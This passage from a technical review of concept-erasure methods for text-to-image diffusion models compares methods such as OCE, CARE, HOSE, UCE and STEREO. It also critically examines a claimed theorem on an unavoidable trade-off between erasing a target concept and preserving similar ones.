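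After cats were removed, the other nine classes averaged 98.71 percent. Even if eight of them scored 100 percent, the ninth must have scored at least 88 percent, so the model could still draw dogs, the class most similar to cats. However, every prompt in this test had the form "a photo of the cat", which is the easiest case for an edit tied to a word.

OCE also did well when it erased 100 celebrities at once, which took 4.3 seconds. A face detector recognised them in 3.4 percent of the pictures meant to show them, compared with 58.7 percent after UCE. It recognised 100 other celebrities in 94.4 percent of their pictures after OCE and 76.8 percent after UCE, compared with 97.5 percent in the unedited model.

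CARE improved on AdaVD for most concepts. When it removed Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.5 in the unedited model to 19.4, slightly below AdaVD's 20.3, and pictures of Mickey Mouse changed less, with an FID of 4.4 instead of 5.7. When it removed Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. But when it removed Snoopy and Mickey together, it removed Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did, with a CLIP score of 22.6 instead of 19.9. Upman and colleagues took the AdaVD figures from the AdaVD paper instead of running the method again.

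Upman and colleagues also tested which concepts to keep. When these included people closely related to Bruce Lee, his CLIP score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, so the erasure became weaker. They explain that the protected directions then contain part of the target. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.1 weakened the erasure even more, raising the score from 17.2 to 30.0, nearly the same as in the unedited model.

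The results for HOSE are mixed. When it was used to remove nudity and violence, a detector found 116 exposed body parts, down from 560 before editing, while UCE left 159. HOSE also damaged ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 34.9 against 38.6 for UCE and 32.6 for the unedited model. But on a broader measure of harmful content, HOSE only lowered the share of harmful images from 3.9 to 2.1 percent, while UCE lowered it to 1.8. The threshold largely determines how much is removed and how much ordinary pictures suffer. The loose setting in every layer left only 54 body parts but raised the FID to 40.3, while the strict setting left 178 with an FID of 31.3.

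Wei and colleagues also removed five kinds of object. Detections fell by 97 percentage points for parachutes but by only 56 for cassette players, a smaller drop that they attribute to overlap with other electronic devices. Removing the tench, a fish, lowered detections of churches and cassette players by 11 points each. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/36, so each of these drops is probably four pictures out of 36. The five objects have little in common, so the test doesn't measure damage to closely related concepts.

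### Concepts as overlapping regions

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind concept algebra, argue that no method can avoid this trade-off. They describe a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction. A prompt's activation is the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, averaged over image positions. The region for "horse" contains the activations of all prompts whose pictures show a horse.

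They then enlarge every region by a radius $\rho$ and define the overlap coefficient $\kappa$ as the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\text{target's region} \cap \text{all other regions})}{\mathrm{vol}(\text{target's region})}$$

Such volumes can't be computed in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They run the same 50 prompt templates for the target and for likely neighbours, changing only the concept word. A target activation counts as shared if some neighbour's activation lies closer to it than the median distance between two target activations. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. For horse, the shared fraction was 0.78 with mare as the only neighbour, 0.41 with donkey and 0.30 with zebra.

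The five targets stay in roughly the same order across layers and steps, but their values change. For example, castle scored 0.77 at step 10 of 50. One of the paper's stability checks also contradicts another result. Wang and colleagues report that the estimate for castle stays at 0.27 when they reduce its neighbours from six to one, yet no single neighbour covers more than 0.12.

The theorem relates two quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the target. The second, $\gamma$, is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. There are two main assumptions:

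1. The probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the activation moves.
2. Erasing the target moves every activation in its region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

The proof starts with a prompt that produces a horse with probability 1. After the edit, the probability is at most $\varepsilon$. By the first assumption, the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, so this assumption already supplies a value for $\Delta$. A fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so the argument concludes that their activations move as well:

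$$\gamma \ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one for a horse and one for a pony. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. If we allow the edited model a 5 percent chance of drawing a horse, its horse activations must move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 = 5.5. With $\kappa = 0.81$, the average movement for other concepts is at least 0.81 × 5.5 = 4.4. For castle, the same calculation gives 1.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\kappa$ is not, $\gamma$ can't be 0, so an edit can't erase one concept perfectly and also preserve the others perfectly.

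### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the five targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP assigned each picture one of 65 labels. "Target erased" is the share of pictures that did not show the target even though the prompt named it. "Neighbours preserved" compares accuracy on neighbouring concepts after the edit with accuracy before it.

| Method | What it changes | Target erased (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
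|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Weights, by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | Weights, by formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | Weights, by training | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | Weights, by training | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| EDiff | Weights, by training | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Weights, by training | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | Weights, by training | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights, by training | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | Weights, by training | 99.8 | 18.0 |
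| SEOT | Generation process | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron | Generation process | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Generation process | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SAFREE | Generation process | 91.4 | 64.7 |

No method both erased more than 90 percent and preserved more than 80 percent on average. CPE and TRUST, which were designed to protect other concepts, came closer than most.

STEREO erased almost everything. The table gives 99.8 percent, although the results for the separate targets average 98.5. STEREO preserved 31.96 percent of the neighbours of castle, 27.60 of cat, 14.71 of horse, 13.75 of bear and 1.81 of dog, which is the order of $\kappa$. SEOT preserved most neighbours, but 24.5 percent of its pictures still showed the target under indirect prompts, which don't name it, compared with 58.7 percent for the unedited model. For dogs, SEOT did not reduce this share, which was 27 percent before the edit and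 30 after.

Sparse autoencoders should suit removal well, since each learned direction is supposed to represent one thing. *Concept Acupuncturist* and SAeUron both use them for erasure. SAeUron finds the directions most specific to the target and sets their activations to zero during generation. Wang and colleagues removed one direction per target. After they removed the direction for horse, the model kept 82 percent of similar concepts but still drew horses in 22 percent of the images prompted to show them. For cat, the figures were 86 and 28 percent. Removing the direction for dog left only 4 percent of similar concepts, and dogs still appeared in 22 percent of the images prompted to show them. The available autoencoder had no direction for castles, and removing one for architecture did not remove castles.

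Five more targets, tested with four of the methods, showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Average preservation fell from 65.0 percent for snake ($\kappa$ = 0.37) to 58.8 percent for car ($\kappa$ = 0.83).

In SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. ESD preserved 90.9 percent of the neighbours of cat, 85.0 percent of those of castle and 77.1 percent of those of dog. These results again followed the order of $\kappa$, but three targets would do so by chance one time in six. Castle's $\kappa$ was 0.72 in SDXL, much higher than the 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

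FLUX lacks the kind of cross-attention layer used for the measurement, and a substitute estimate was near 1 even for unrelated concepts. But ESD clearly damaged similar concepts, preserving only 35.6 to 40.5 percent of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, compared with more than 95 percent of unrelated concepts.

Using the same kind of estimate, Wang and colleagues found overlap for nine of ten concepts in SDXL's CLIP embeddings, but no measurable overlap for any of the five targets in the T5 embeddings that FLUX uses. Removing the targets from FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts, so concepts that are separate in the text embedding can still be hard to separate in the image model. Wang and colleagues report this comparison without claiming to have found the cause.

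### Does the bound hold?

Two concepts can have separate directions even when their regions overlap. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the scene and ranges from 0 to 100, and the second is 0 for horses and 1 for donkeys. With a radius of 10, the enlarged regions overlap by about 95 percent. But an edit can turn every horse into a donkey by moving it from 0 to 1 on the second coordinate, without moving any donkey. If the probability of a horse falls at a constant rate as the second coordinate goes from 0 to 1, then $L$ is 1 and the bound wrongly requires the donkeys to move by at least 0.95 on average.

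The proof fails at the step where it enlarges the regions. It shows that activations inside the horse region must move, then concludes "by continuity" that all activations within the radius must move too. But continuity allows the movement to shrink to zero over that distance.

The first assumption does support a weaker bound. If a donkey prompt's activation lies at a distance $r$ from a horse's, its probability of producing a horse is at least $1 - Lr$, so the edit has to move it by at least

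$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - r$$

In the example this is zero. Damage is unavoidable only when a prompt about another concept already had a real chance of producing the target.

A second gap is that $\kappa$ is the share of the horse region that other concepts occupy, but the bound depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that land in the horse region. An additional assumption in the appendix is that the second share is at least as large as the first, which is hard to believe because $\gamma$ averages over all other concepts equally. The horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels, or 11 percent. Even if all their prompts landed in the horse region, the second share could reach 81 percent only if most prompts for things like cacti and violins landed there too. Averaging over neighbours alone would help, but the two shares could still differ.

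Even a correct bound on $\gamma$ would not guarantee damaged pictures. The first assumption implies that a small movement of the activation changes the picture only a little, but not that a large movement changes it a lot. In the paper's own measurements, ESD moved the activations of dog's neighbours by 235 units and preserved 93.5 percent of the neighbours, while STEREO moved those of castle's neighbours by only 76 units and preserved 32 percent. Wang and colleagues treat the classifier's accuracy as a stand-in for $\gamma$, but these two results suggest that the accuracy measures something else.

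The constant $L$ is also uncertain. Besides the value of 0.174, Wang and colleagues calculate the value $L$ would need for STEREO to meet the bound exactly, which is about 0.0034 for all five targets. They take the agreement between targets as support for the theorem and attribute the fiftyfold gap between the two values to the constant varying from place to place. But the two values are in different units, since one calculation averages activations over image positions and the other does not.

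The agreement also depends on combining $\kappa$ from the middle of the network with movements from a later layer. If their estimates of $\kappa$ for that later layer are used instead, the same calculation gives values from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle. In response to doubts about the constants, they say that $L$ stands for the effective behaviour of the whole network, and that their claims depend on the ranking of targets by $\kappa$, not its exact values.

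### When the neighbour is a kind of the target

Another problem with the ranking is that many of the neighbours are examples of the erased concept. Dog's neighbours are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, and a model that can't draw dogs should not be able to draw these either. STEREO's 1.81 percent is therefore close to what complete erasure requires. In ordinary usage, four of bear's five neighbours are bears, four of horse's seven are horses, one of cat's five is a cat, and castle's are mostly other buildings. Ranking the concepts by the share of neighbours that are examples of them again gives the same order as $\kappa$ and STEREO's results.

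Wang and colleagues respond that $\kappa$ measures overlap in activations, not category membership. The additional targets partly support this, since all seven neighbours of snake are snakes and its $\kappa$ is only 0.37. But the same target shows that the measure of clean erasure can give odd results. ESD's result for snake counts as one of the few clean erasures because the model stopped drawing snakes when asked for a snake but kept 81 percent of its accuracy on cobras, pythons and other kinds of snake.

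STEREO did harm concepts that are distinct from the target. When it removed horses, seven neighbouring concepts kept an average of 14.71 percent. Even if mares, stallions, foals and ponies kept nothing, donkeys, zebras and mules kept at most 34 percent on average. By the same reasoning, lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs kept at most 35 percent on average after it removed cats. The figure for castle's neighbours was 32 percent. But once we exclude neighbours that are kinds of the target, these results no longer show that the damage grows with $\kappa$.

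### What the subspace methods could answer

The thirteen methods Wang and colleagues tested did not include OCE, CARE or HOSE. They did include UCE, which protected neighbouring concepts better than the other twelve even though it was run without a list of concepts to preserve. Defenders of the subspace methods could fairly argue that the comparison left out the part of their approach meant to protect neighbours. They could also argue that these methods need only a separate direction for the target concept, which may exist even if the concepts' regions overlap almost completely.

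However, their own results support a milder form of the trade-off. CARE erased Bruce Lee less well when it had to protect people related to him, and HOSE struggled to erase the cassette player. In both cases, the target may have had too few distinctive features for the edit to remove. OCE's rotation has the same difficulty, because a very similar protected concept limits how far the target can rotate.

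These methods are also narrower in scope than the theorem. Editing keys and values changes how the model processes the words of a prompt, but $\varepsilon$ covers every prompt, including those that never mention the target. A fair test would protect donkeys, zebras and mules, leave mares and foals out of the score, and measure the erasure with both direct and indirect prompts. No one has yet reported such a test for any of the three methods.
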